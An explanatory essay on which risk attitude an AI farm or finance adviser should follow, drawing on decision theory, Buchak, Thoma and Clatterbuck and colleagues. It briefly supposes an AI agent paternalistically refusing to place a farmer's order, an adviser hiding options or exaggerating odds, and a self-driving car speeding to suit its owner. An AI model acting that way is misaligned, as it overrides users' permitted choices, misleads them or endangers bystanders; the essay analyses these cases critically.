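# Whose risk attitude should an AI adviser follow?

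## The question and an example household

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends a course of action to a person who will bear the result, such as someone choosing a pension fund, a medical treatment or a crop. Often one option has the better average result and another is safer, so the adviser can't decide which to recommend from the odds alone. It also needs a risk attitude, meaning a view of how much to give up in average result for less uncertainty or a better worst case. People's risk attitudes differ, so the adviser's builders have to decide whose it should follow, and how it can find out what a particular user will accept and can survive.

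Farming is a clear example of the problem, and farmers already use AI advisers. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes smallholders who use basic smartphones to get guidance in local languages on crops, pests, weather and markets. In its announcement *Cultivating the Future* (2026), Digital Green reports that its FarmerChat assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, has over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil.

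### One household, two methods

A hypothetical farming household needs 100 units of grain a year. It knows an old growing method and is considering a new one, which requires a loan for seed and fertiliser. It has no grain stored and is choosing a method for the coming year. One year in five is bad, and nobody can predict which.

| | Good year (4 in 5) | Bad year (1 in 5) | Average | Shortfall in a bad year |
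|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 120 | 105 | 117 | none |
| New method, after repaying the loan | 180 | 60 | 156 | 40 |

The average column gives each method's expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. For the old method that is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 105 = 117, and for the new one 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 60 = 156. A risk-neutral adviser, which ranks options only by their average result, would recommend the new method because its average is 39 units, or a third, higher.

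The household's survival threshold is 100 units. Below this level of income or consumption, it suffers severe or lasting harm, such as hunger or having to sell the ox it ploughs with. The household never falls below the threshold with the old method, but it does in every bad year with the new one.

A risk-averse household may still choose the new method. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, give the usual definition: a person is risk averse about a good, whether money or anything else, if she prefers a sure amount of it to any gamble with the same average. A risk-averse household would therefore rather have 156 units for certain than the new method, but it doesn't have that option. Its actual alternative averages 39 units less than the new method, and plenty of risk-averse people would still take the gamble.

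The choice depends on how risk averse the household is. One way to express this is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a person would accept in place of a risky option. For a risk-neutral household, the new method's certainty equivalent is its average harvest, 156 units. If the household would accept a guaranteed 130 units instead, it is giving up 26 units of average harvest for certainty. It should adopt the new method if that method has a higher certainty equivalent than the old one.

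### Expected value and expected utility

The standard theory of rational choice does not tell people to maximise expected grain or expected money. It tells them to maximise expected utility, the same weighted average taken over how much each result is worth to the person:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

Here each p is a probability, each x is a result, and u(x) is the worth of that result. The household would compare 0.8 × u(180) + 0.2 × u(60) with 0.8 × u(120) + 0.2 × u(105), and which is larger depends on u.

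The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although the odds and prizes are the same. Each further ducat adds less to a person's life than the last, so the 9,000 the pauper would give up are worth more to him than the extra he might win. The graph of u therefore rises but flattens. Anyone who maximises expected utility and has such a curve for money or grain will be averse to risk in it.

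Economists often describe the flattening with a single number, relative risk aversion, written γ. It measures how strongly a person dislikes proportional swings in wealth or consumption, and a value of 0 means the person is risk neutral. In the usual formula, the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x^γ, where x is the amount the household already has. With γ = 2, an extra unit of grain is worth nine times as much to a household with 60 units as to one with 180. Two risk-averse households can need opposite advice if they differ in γ. For a household with γ = 2, the certainty equivalent of the new method is about 129 units, against 117 for the old, so the household should switch. For one with γ = 3, the new method's certainty equivalent is only about 112 units, while the old method's is almost unchanged, so the household should keep the old method.

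An instruction such as "maximise expected outcomes" is ambiguous until somebody specifies the outcome. The new method has the larger expected harvest, at 156 units of grain compared with 117, but if the household eats at most 100 units, the old method has the higher expected consumption, at 100 units compared with 92.

The same ambiguity causes confusion in writing about AI. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, and they conclude that expected-utility theory ranks the two equally. That is right if the numbers are amounts of utility, as they intend. If the numbers were dollars, a person could maximise expected utility and still refuse the second bet.

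### Three reasons to refuse

The household might turn the new method down because extra grain is of little use to it. Stefánsson and Bradley borrow a story from the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to stake it on a coin flip between no copies and three because a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him, not because he is afraid of risk. A household far from any market could be in the same position. Suppose anything beyond 120 units rots, and relatives would see the household through a lean year. The new method then gives it 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 108 usable units on average, fewer than the 117 it gets now.

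Another reason is a dislike of risk itself. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, imagines a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and must either lose two years for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing eighteen. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, slightly less than the sure loss, yet refusing the gamble seems reasonable.

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, develops a theory for such people. It starts with an option's worst result and adds the possible gain above it, multiplied by a weight that may be smaller than the gain's probability. If w is the weight on a good year, then for a household that values every unit of grain equally, the new method scores 60 + 120w and the old one 105 + 15w. The old method scores higher only if w is below about 0.43, although good years have a probability of 0.8. The household would have to be very cautious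 to use so low a weight, so dislike of risk alone is a somewhat implausible explanation for this refusal.

The remaining reason to refuse is the threshold. A household might value each unit equally and not dislike risk itself, yet still refuse because something terrible happens below 100 units. It will refuse if that harm is as bad as losing a further 195 units of grain, since a one-in-five chance of losing 195 units cancels the 39-unit advantage. If a bad year means losing the land, 195 units is a reasonable estimate of the harm.

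The three refusals look identical from outside, but they call for different help. Suppose a charity promised to top up any harvest below 100 units. A household that feared the shortfall would now adopt the new method. A household whose surplus rots would still decline, because the new method's 116 usable units would fall just short of the old method's 117.

Expected-utility theory easily accounts for two of these reasons, because the uselessness of surplus grain and the harm of a shortfall both affect how much an outcome is worth. Dislike of risk itself is harder to account for. Buchak contrasts Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, with Bob, who enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but wants a guarantee. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100, and the standard theory has to represent both with the same kind of utility curve, one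 that flattens as money increases.

For Bob this leads to odd results at higher stakes. Buchak cites the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that a person who maximises expected utility and would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum whatever. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet no matter how large the gain.

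Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reply that the standard theory can separate the two attitudes. They treat u as two functions, one applied to the other. The inner function gives the worth of money when nothing is uncertain, which they define by how a person trades money against a second good. The outer function gives the person's attitude to pure risk. Two people can then value money identically and still accept different gambles. But choices between money gambles reveal only u as a whole, so separating the two functions takes other evidence. An adviser that knows only that a household refused the new method therefore can't tell how much of the refusal reflects the household's valuation of money and how much reflects its attitude to risk.

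### Willing and able

From the start, an adviser needs a related distinction that financial regulators make between risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person is willing to take, and risk capacity, which is how large a loss they can absorb without severe harm. *Assessing suitability* (2011), guidance from the Financial Services Authority, the UK regulator at the time, refers to the risk a customer is "willing and able to take" and judges capacity by whether a loss would materially lower the customer's standard of living. The regulator found that most advisers asked about attitude, but many failed to take proper account of capacity.

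The example household can have either tolerance or capacity without the other. If it is eager for the 180 units but has no reserves, its tolerance is high and its capacity is low. In a bad year, the old method leaves it only 5 units above the threshold, and the new method would give it 45 units fewer than the old one. If the same household had 40 units in a dry store, it could survive one bad year with the new method, even if everyone in it dreaded the risk.

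### Whose attitude

There are four main candidates for the risk attitude that determines the recommendation. The obvious one is the user's, and following it instead of the adviser's or an outside standard is called deference. The second is that of the developer, the company that builds the adviser and answers for it when advice goes wrong. The third is society's, since lenders, neighbours and grain buyers feel the effects when many households take the same gamble. The fourth is a fixed rule that applies to everyone, such as "maximise average grain" or "never recommend a method that can leave a household short".

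Thoma sorts the possible answers by which risk attitudes a person may use when choosing for somebody else. On a deferential view, she must use the other person's attitude, or her best guess at it. On a required view, she must use one particular attitude, whoever she is choosing for. On a permissive view, she may use any reasonable attitude, including her own. These views matter only if reasonable people can differ about risk, because if rationality allowed just one attitude, a rational adviser and a rational user would share it.

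What the household is told to do can depend on whose risk attitude the adviser follows. The adviser will recommend the new method if it follows a developer that cares only about average yields, and the old one if it follows a rule against any shortfall. If it defers to the household, it could recommend either method, depending on what the household wants.

### Advising and acting

An adviser recommends a step and the user decides whether to take it, while an agent, as the term is used here, takes the step itself, such as signing for the loan or ordering the seed. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a chatbot's effects on the world mostly pass through a person who can ignore it, whereas an AI agent's do not. An adviser can also describe both methods, explain what a bad year would mean, and let the household apply its own risk attitude. An agent has to settle on one method, so it must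 apply someone's risk attitude.

Advising differs from deciding, but by less than it seems, because people often follow advice. Digital Green cites a 2025 study by the research firm 60 Decibels in which 70 per cent of farmers applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, also by 60 Decibels, covers 450 Kenyan users, most of whom were new to digital advice and trusted it. Neither result shows that farmers would borrow money because an app recommended it, and much of the advice may have cost little to try. Still, a recommendation can nearly settle the decision for a user who has no other expert to ask.

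EU financial firms must make suitable recommendations when they advise and suitable decisions when they manage a client's money, according to a consultation paper from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2022). Farm advisers may soon need a similar rule that covers both giving advice and acting on a farmer's behalf. In February 2026, Digital Green was preparing to add an OpenAI agent to FarmerChat so that the assistant could compare local fertiliser prices and arrange the purchase.

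## Choosing between the user's attitude and a fixed standard

### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build an AI that handles risk for somebody. A proxy copies its user's risk attitude and tries to choose as the user would. The developer of an off-the-shelf tool either fixes its risk attitude or lets users change it only within limits, and people use the tool because it gets good results.

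Their human examples of a proxy are an estate's executor and a public-relations representative. Their example of a tool is the short list of funds that American employers offer in workplace pensions, which experts draw up and savers choose from. They reproduce a similar list from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one 10 per cent a year, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent. Even a novice can see roughly what each choice involves, and no portfolio on the list is entirely in shares or entirely in bonds.

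A proxy for farmers would have to learn how each household feels about a bad harvest, and it might give opposite advice to two neighbours with identical fields. A tool might come in a cautious and a bold version, and each version would give both neighbours the same advice. The tool's practical advantage is that its developer can publish a track record, such as how many households using the bold version ran short of grain in the last drought. A proxy fitted to one household has no comparable record, because nobody else has used it.

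Whether an adviser should copy the user's risk attitude also depends on its job. Lawyers and personal assistants stand in for their clients and have a special duty to act as the client would, while doctors and travel agents don't. An adviser that compares two growing methods is more like a travel agent, since nobody would mistake its recommendation for the household's own view. The case for copying the household's attitude is stronger when the adviser negotiates loans in the household's name.

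### Do people value their risk attitude for itself?

The choice between the models depends mainly on what a risk attitude means to the person who has it. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with a cautious saver whose financial adviser secretly puts all her retirement money into a very risky investment. It pays off, and she ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have given her. Has she lost anything she values?

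If her caution was only a strategy for having enough money, she has lost nothing, because she has the money. This is the instrumental view of risk attitudes, and it suits the tool model. On the intrinsic view, she also minds the exposure itself, so the adviser took something from her however well the investment did. That view favours a proxy. (She may have a complaint about consent either way, but that is a separate matter.)

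Buchak holds that risk attitudes are instrumental, while Stefánsson and Bradley think people value chances in themselves, much as they value outcomes. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma works out what each view implies for someone choosing on another person's behalf. If people value chances in themselves, any reason to respect what a person wants is also a reason to respect her risk attitude. If risk attitudes are merely instrumental, the argument for deference is much weaker. Thoma compares them to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two equally good lettuces. A friend who shopped for her and took the right one would hardly be disrespecting her. A cautious person might even be glad to have someone bolder act for her.

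The lettuce comparison doesn't fit the example household well, though. The lettuces are equally good by the shopper's own standards, whereas a household that refuses the new method thinks one option is clearly worse. Even if its caution is purely a strategy, the purpose is to avoid hunger, and an adviser that ignores it exposes the family to a risk of hunger they would have avoided. The comparison works better when little is at stake, such as in choosing which of two similar seed varieties to try in a corner of the garden.

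Most people probably have attitudes of both kinds. A farmer may dread the months of waiting for rain and also think that playing safe is the best way to keep the farm. As Thoma points out, the two would be hard to tell apart in practice, so a developer can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter. But the adviser can ask whether the household would like it to be bolder than they are.

### The three views applied to the household

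Thoma's three views imply different advice for the example household. In the calculations so far, the new method is better for a household with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, and the old method is better for one with a γ of 3, each judged by the household's own risk attitude. Suppose that a γ of 3 is the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

| View | Household with γ = 2 | Household with γ = 3 |
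|---|---|---|
| Deferential: use the household's attitude | New | Old |
| Required: always be risk neutral | New | New |
| Required: always use the most cautious reasonable attitude | Old | Old |
| Permissive: use any reasonable attitude | Either | Either |

Each required standard gives one of the two households advice it would reject if it understood the odds. Such standards are still common. Health economists often measure how much people value different states of health when nothing is uncertain, then recommend the treatment with the highest average value. As Thoma notes, this means making risk-neutral choices for patients, whatever their own attitudes to risk.

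Under the permissive view, two farming apps could give the same household opposite advice without either developer doing anything wrong. Thoma takes the main argument for this view from the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thinks people may reasonably be more cautious for others than those others would be for themselves, because they don't want a disaster to happen "on my watch". That is understandable in a relative who will be with the family through a hungry season, but much less persuasive for a software company, which mostly has its reputation and legal position to protect. Thoma adds that if the choice of attitude belongs to the person deciding, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the other person but not bolder.

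There are two main arguments for the deferential view. The first is that a person's risk attitude partly determines which gambles are in her interest, so the new method could be good for one household and bad for its neighbour. The second is that respecting people's autonomy means choosing as they would choose. Deference is still not simple to apply. A household might be cautious about this year's harvest and equally cautious about still being poor in ten years, and those two attitudes can favour different methods.

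People don't reliably defer to others' risk attitudes when choosing for them. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people's choices for others had relatively little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. People were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk* (Ballyk, 2025) reports an experiment in which one person made risky choices that affected both themselves and a recipient. Just over a third of the deciders were willing to accommodate the recipient's risk preferences, and they tended to favour preferences close to their own. These findings don't show that deference is wrong, but developers who want it will have to design for it, because copying ordinary human behaviour won't produce it.

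### The case for maximising expected utility

All three views assume there is more than one rational way to handle risk. Many decision theorists think the only rational way is to maximise expected utility. They have two main arguments, one from axioms and one from long-run results.

The axioms are conditions that any sensible set of preferences should meet. One is that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. Another, usually called independence, is that any part two gambles have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

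Most people break the independence condition in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, they can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Both choices offer the same swap, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Within each choice, the remaining 89 per cent is the same whichever option they pick, so by the independence condition anyone who makes the swap in one choice should also make it in the other.

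Even if defenders of the axioms are right that the usual answers are a mistake, the axioms don't determine what an adviser should recommend to the household. A household with γ = 2 and one with γ = 3 can both satisfy every axiom and prefer different methods. An adviser that maximises expected utility has to use somebody's utility curve, and if it uses the household's, it is already deferring to the household's attitude to risk. The axioms support a fixed standard only if we also assume that utility measures just how much outcomes are worth, and not dislike of risk.

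Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the long-run argument with a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse a single flip but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 a flip, and the chance of being behind after a hundred flips is only about 7 per cent. People who refuse every favourable gamble will almost certainly do worse over a lifetime than people who accept them.

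The household also makes its choice repeatedly, once a year, so the argument seems to favour the new method. But it depends on getting through the first year. If that year is good, the household has 80 units left over, and if the grain keeps, it can cover the shortfall from two later bad years. If the first year is bad, the household is 40 units short with nothing in store. It may have to sell its ox, and then it can't go on using the new method and wait for the average to come right. The long-run argument is therefore fairly good for a household with a year's surplus in the barn and poor for one starting from nothing. (A developer with a million users might average over them instead, which raises problems of its own.)

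### Buchak's reply

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) denies that rationality requires averaging. Her example is someone deciding whether to leave a dull but stable job for a start-up. On a scale of how much each outcome is worth to this person, the present job scores 4. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of a result worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its average is 4.01, so a person who maximises expected utility should narrowly prefer it.

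Under Buchak's theory, a more cautious person can weight an 80 per cent chance of something better at only 0.64, and a 30 per cent chance of something even better at 0.09. The start-up then scores about 3.1, so they should clearly stay where they are. A bolder person, who gives those chances more weight than their probabilities, could score it at nearly 4.9.

Buchak argues that all three people can be rational. Knowing how much each outcome is worth and how likely it is doesn't determine how to combine them into one score. Weighting each outcome by its probability is one method, but she sees no special reason to favor it. A person has to decide how much a better best case makes up for a worse worst case, which she compares to balancing prudence against venturesomeness.

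This reply doesn't justify every attitude. Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes, which are merely consistent, from reasonable ones. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident may be coherent, but most people would say she gives the worst case far too much importance. Buchak admits that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, which becomes a serious problem when she turns to choices for other people.

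### When the adviser doesn't know the user's attitude

An adviser often knows nothing about a user's attitude to risk. Buchak's example is an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice.

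Her general rule, which she calls the Risk Principle, is to follow the other person's risk attitude if you know it and otherwise to assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes you don't know, where most people's preference for chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate. She thinks you shouldn't take a risk for a stranger if a sizeable minority of people would refuse it, even if most would take it.

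Buchak's justification concerns what you could say to the person afterwards. A very bad result needs a stronger defence than a slightly disappointing one. If you avoid heat and someone's moderate pain doesn't improve, it sounds fine to tell them that heat might have made things much worse. It sounds irresponsible to use heat, leave them in intense pain, and then explain that it might have cured a spasm. Buchak doesn't consider only the worst case, though, because someone who misses out on a large benefit also deserves an explanation.

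For the example household, the advice depends on what "within reason" includes. The rule favours the old method if γ = 3 is reasonable, but the new one if reasonable caution stops at γ = 2. The developer therefore has to decide where that limit lies.

Clatterbuck and colleagues' more basic objection is that the rule accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A household that keeps the old method on an app's advice gives up an average of 39 units of grain a year, which might have paid for school fees or a tin roof. They compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests, one of which misses more sick people while the other wrongly flags more healthy ones. Which test is better depends on which error does more harm. They argue that deciding in advance that losses matter more than missed gains already assumes a strong kind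 of risk aversion.

That objection is good when both outcomes leave the person reasonably well off. It is weaker for the example household, which would go hungry in the new method's bad years. A developer can think hunger is worse than going without a tin roof without being risk averse about everything.

Vulnerable users might seem to need the most caution, and Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, argues for something similar in the case of companies and aid agencies whose decisions affect people in poor countries. Under what Jonker calls the Vulnerability Veto, an organisation that can't reliably follow those people's own risk attitudes should be risk averse about losses to the most vulnerable. One reason is that the poor may not recover from a loss. Another is that the organisation often has an incentive to take more risk than the people affected would want, and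 those people have an incentive to sound less worried than they are. A farmer who wants a loan, for example, is unlikely to say much about the risk of drought.

Hecht (2021), by contrast, argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone even when a safer one has higher expected utility. According to Thoma, Hecht has in mind gambles that might lift a person above the level of a minimally decent life. For example, a second household might get 85 units every year from its old method, which is never enough. Another method gives it an even chance of 120 or 40. The average is only 80, but this is the household's one chance of having enough to eat.

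Jonker and Hecht are both convincing because their arguments fit people on different sides of the survival threshold. The example household is just above it and has a lot to lose, so caution makes sense if the adviser knows nothing else. The second household is below it, and caution would mean certain hunger. A default that depends on the user's position relative to the threshold is therefore better than one level of caution for everybody. However, the second household's bad outcome is so severe that an adviser should be very reluctant to choose the gamble without asking.

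Buchak's rule is part of a larger theory about how societies should share benefits and burdens. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that this theory rests on untenable assumptions, including that people agreeing on a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. This criticism concerns distribution across a society, so it largely doesn't affect the advice about the sore shoulder. Buchak is still working on the connection. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single scheme for taking risks on behalf of others, whether their attitudes are known or unknown, and described several ways to fill in its details.

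An AI adviser should rarely need a default for long, because it can ask about the person's risk attitude in seconds. Under Buchak's rule, the adviser follows the person's own attitude as soon as it knows what that is.

### Doctors and financial advisers

Most doctors now accept that the patient's values determine how good or bad an outcome is. Makins (2023) argues in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that doctors should also defer to the patient's risk attitude.

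In Makins's example, a patient has either a mostly harmless condition or a severe, disabling one. Treatment cures the severe disease but has unpleasant side effects for everyone. Withholding it could lead to the best result or the worst, so treating is the safer choice. Two patients might agree about the odds and about how bad the side effects and the disease are, yet disagree about whether to have the treatment. Makins thinks the usual arguments for respecting a patient's values also apply to attitudes to risk. If respecting autonomy means choosing roughly as the patient would, the doctor has to take account of how the patient handles risk. And if people's preferences are a good guide to what benefits them, there is no obvious reason to exclude preferences about risk.

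Makins adds that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one the patient usually shows. One patient might always play safe but wish she didn't, because she keeps missing out on worthwhile treatments. Another might be a habitual gambler who regrets being one. It would be strange for a doctor to copy either habit.

The refinement is sensible, but a doctor can't easily check what a patient would endorse on reflection, and one who disagrees with a patient could always claim that the patient's "real" attitude was different. An AI adviser could do the same to a million farmers. The safest version is for the adviser to ask households whether they are happy with how cautious they are, and to depart from their usual attitude only if they say they want to change.

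Doctors and financial advisers give a lot of weight to a client's attitude to risk, but they don't simply follow instructions, and they can refuse to take part in something reckless. A doctor doesn't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants or perform any operation that a daring one requests. A financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the adviser doesn't have to help him do it.

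### Paternalism and mistakes

A person acts paternalistically when she interferes with someone's autonomy without their consent because she thinks it will benefit them. Disagreeing with a user isn't paternalistic in this sense. If an adviser says it would keep the old method because a bad year with the new one would leave the family 40 units short, the family can still ignore it. It would be paternalistic to leave the new method out of the answer, or to exaggerate how often bad years come so that the family keeps the old one. An agent can be paternalistic more easily, because it can refuse to place the family's order.

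The choice is hardest when the user's caution seems to rest on a mistake. Often the mistake is about the facts, and the user's risk attitude is fine. Suppose a household with γ = 2 believes that every second year is bad. The new method then has a certainty equivalent of 90 units and the old one 112, so the household sensibly refuses to switch. If it learns that only one year in five is bad, the certainty equivalents become 129 and 117, and it should switch. The adviser should correct the household's estimate of the odds and ask again, because if it took the original refusal as evidence of extreme caution, it would go on recommending the wrong method.

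People can also defeat their own aims even when they have the facts right. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a secure retirement and picks the safest option for every investment. Each choice feels prudent, but together they almost guarantee a much smaller pension. An AI that learned from her approval would make this worse, because she would reward it for each safe suggestion. The adviser can show her the likely result of the whole series of choices, which she can't easily see from any one of them.

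Choices like those in Allais's example have no such remedy, because people disagree about whether they are mistakes. Makins leaves open whether doctors choosing for a patient should follow the patient's preferences even when those preferences really are irrational. An adviser doesn't have to resolve this, because it can point out the inconsistency to the user. If the user understands it and still wants the certain million, the adviser has nothing left to correct.

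### Reckless users and people who didn't choose the risk

The case for deferring to the user's attitude is much weaker when somebody else bears the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose owner hates being late. If the car followed this attitude too closely, it might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, and other people on the road never agreed to that risk.

In the example household, the person with the phone may be a farmer who is eager for the 180 units, while his children and elderly mother eat from the same store. His tolerance for risk doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Jonker proposes a Participation Principle, under which people who will bear the results of a risky decision should take part in making it. Guessing at their attitudes is a poor substitute, because the methods for measuring attitudes are unreliable and a person's willingness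 to take risks can vary from one matter to another. Some decisions also change what people care about afterwards.

Adults in the household can take part if the adviser suggests that the farmer talk to them, but small children can't. Under Buchak's rule, the adviser would assume that the children are as cautious as is reasonable. She extends the rule to groups by following the most cautious reasonable attitude among the members. Applied strictly, that would let one very cautious relative block every new seed variety. Jonker's veto is narrower because it covers only losses to the most vulnerable, and it suits a household better.

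The adviser could follow the farmer's attitude to risk as long as a bad year would leave everyone with enough to eat. With 40 units in store, it could reasonably let the farmer's boldness decide whether it recommends the loan. Without the store, it should tell the farmer plainly that his children would go short of food one year in five, and it shouldn't recommend the loan on his enthusiasm alone. He can still take the loan, since it is his farm.

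### What developers owe their users

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to divide control between user and developer. The table gives an example of each for a farm adviser, ordered from least developer control to most.

| Arrangement | Example for a farm adviser |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | It recommends whatever this household would choose |
| Deference with guardrails | It does the same, but won't follow a reckless attitude |
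| Adjustable default | It starts out risk neutral and moves partway towards the household's attitude |
| Group data | It uses the attitude typical of similar farmers |
| Menu | The household picks a cautious or a bold version |
| Fixed by subject | It is more cautious about loans than about planting dates |
| Fixed throughout | It has one attitude for every user and every question |

Deference with guardrails fits the household best because it follows the household's own attitude while protecting the children. A menu is a reasonable fallback if the adviser can get only a rough idea of that attitude. Group data is the least attractive option. For instance, a woman who asks about the new method shouldn't get more cautious advice just because women are, on average, more risk averse than men.

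Developers have their own reasons to want control over an adviser's risk attitude. Manufacturers generally have a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and a developer can easily foresee that a family with no reserves might go hungry after borrowing on an app's advice. The developer would be negligent if it never tested what its adviser tells such families, and reckless if it found the problem in testing and released the adviser anyway.

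It is unclear how courts will treat AI advice about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements, but the tribunal made it pay. Because that case concerned a false statement, a farmer who received accurate odds and then had a bad year would have a much harder argument to make.

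Liability can also make developers too cautious. The law is more likely to compensate people for losses than for gains they never had the chance to make. A family that loses its ox after taking an app's advice may sue, but nobody sues over the larger harvests they would have had with a method the app never recommended. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore recommend the old method to everyone. A developer that earns commission on loans or fertiliser has the opposite incentive. In both cases, advice that serves the company can easily be mistaken for a view about what is good for the household.

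Asking the user to approve each decision doesn't remove the developer's responsibility. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the human supervisor to act, yet she was the only party criminally charged. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval counts only if the person giving it has the information and time to make a real decision. A farmer who taps "confirm" on a fertiliser loan hasn't accepted the risk of a bad year if the app never told him he could end up 40 units short.

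## Advising many users at once

The developer of a popular adviser decides once how it will handle risk, and that decision affects everyone who asks it for advice. The developer could therefore judge the new method by its combined results for all users instead of by what it might do to one family. Judged this way, the method looks much safer, which seems to be a reason to overrule the caution of individual households.

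### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whom an AI system stands in for when it makes a risky choice, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system could stand in for a low-level agent, such as a driver or a farmer, who is the individual who would otherwise have chosen. It could also stand in for a high-level agent, such as a developer or a regulator, who controls many such choices at once. In the terms of the previous section, an adviser built on the proxy model stands in for its user, while an off-the-shelf tool may stand in for its developer.

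A choice that is reasonable when made once can be unreasonable as a policy. In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At one, the team is sure to save one person, and at the other it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks that choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

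Suppose a developer must set one policy for a hundred independent choices of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100, and that chance shrinks further as the number of choices grows. Refusing to gamble therefore looks far too cautious. Thoma concludes that a system standing in for its developer should be risk neutral in each choice, while one standing in for its user should sometimes be risk averse. The user and developer can differ without either being inconsistent, because the developer faces all hundred choices together and the user does not.

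AI designers usually adopt the developer's position without discussing it. They define a measure of how well the system achieves its goals, then program or train it to maximise the expected value of that measure. This makes the system risk neutral about its goals.

Thoma finds good arguments on both sides. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and users have to live with the results, so there is a case for letting each user decide. But the developer determines thousands of results, and being cautious on each user's behalf would almost certainly make the total worse. Luck also partly determines which users end up in a dangerous situation, so it seems unfair to hold the unlucky ones responsible. In a shorter article on the problem, Thoma suggests that the right answer may vary with the context, but that no design can satisfy both sides.

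For the example household, the case for following the user's risk attitude starts out stronger. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to begin with, and families chose their own growing methods long before there was an app. The case for following the developer's risk attitude depends on it producing much better total results across users.

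### A million copies of the household

Suppose a million households identical to the example one all follow the same advice.

| | All keep the old method | All adopt the new one, bad years independent | All adopt the new one, bad years shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total harvest | 117 million | 156 million | 156 million |
| Households short of grain | None | About 200,000 every year | None in four years out of five, all of them in the fifth |
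| Total shortfall | None | About 8 million units every year | 40 million units in a drought year |
| Chance that the total harvest is below the old method's | – | Practically zero | 1 in 5 |

If bad years hit households independently, Thoma's argument seems to apply perfectly. Total grain rises by a third, and the chance of a worse total is negligible. But the developer can be just as sure that about a fifth of its users will go hungry. In about 19 years out of 20, the number of hungry households will be between 199,200 and 200,800.

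The rescue example doesn't have this problem, because the rescue centre's goal is to save lives, and lives saved can be added up. But grain matters mainly because people eat it. A developer that counted households with enough food would find the old method better every year.

Before a developer can be risk neutral, it has to decide what to add up. Thoma's argument is only about dislike of risk itself, which she calls pure risk aversion. A developer can accept it and still count a unit of grain as worth more to a hungry family. Suppose every household has a γ of 3, entirely because hunger is so harmful. If the developer adds up what the harvests are worth to the families, the old method will almost certainly have the higher total. If γ is 2 for the same reason, the new method almost certainly will.

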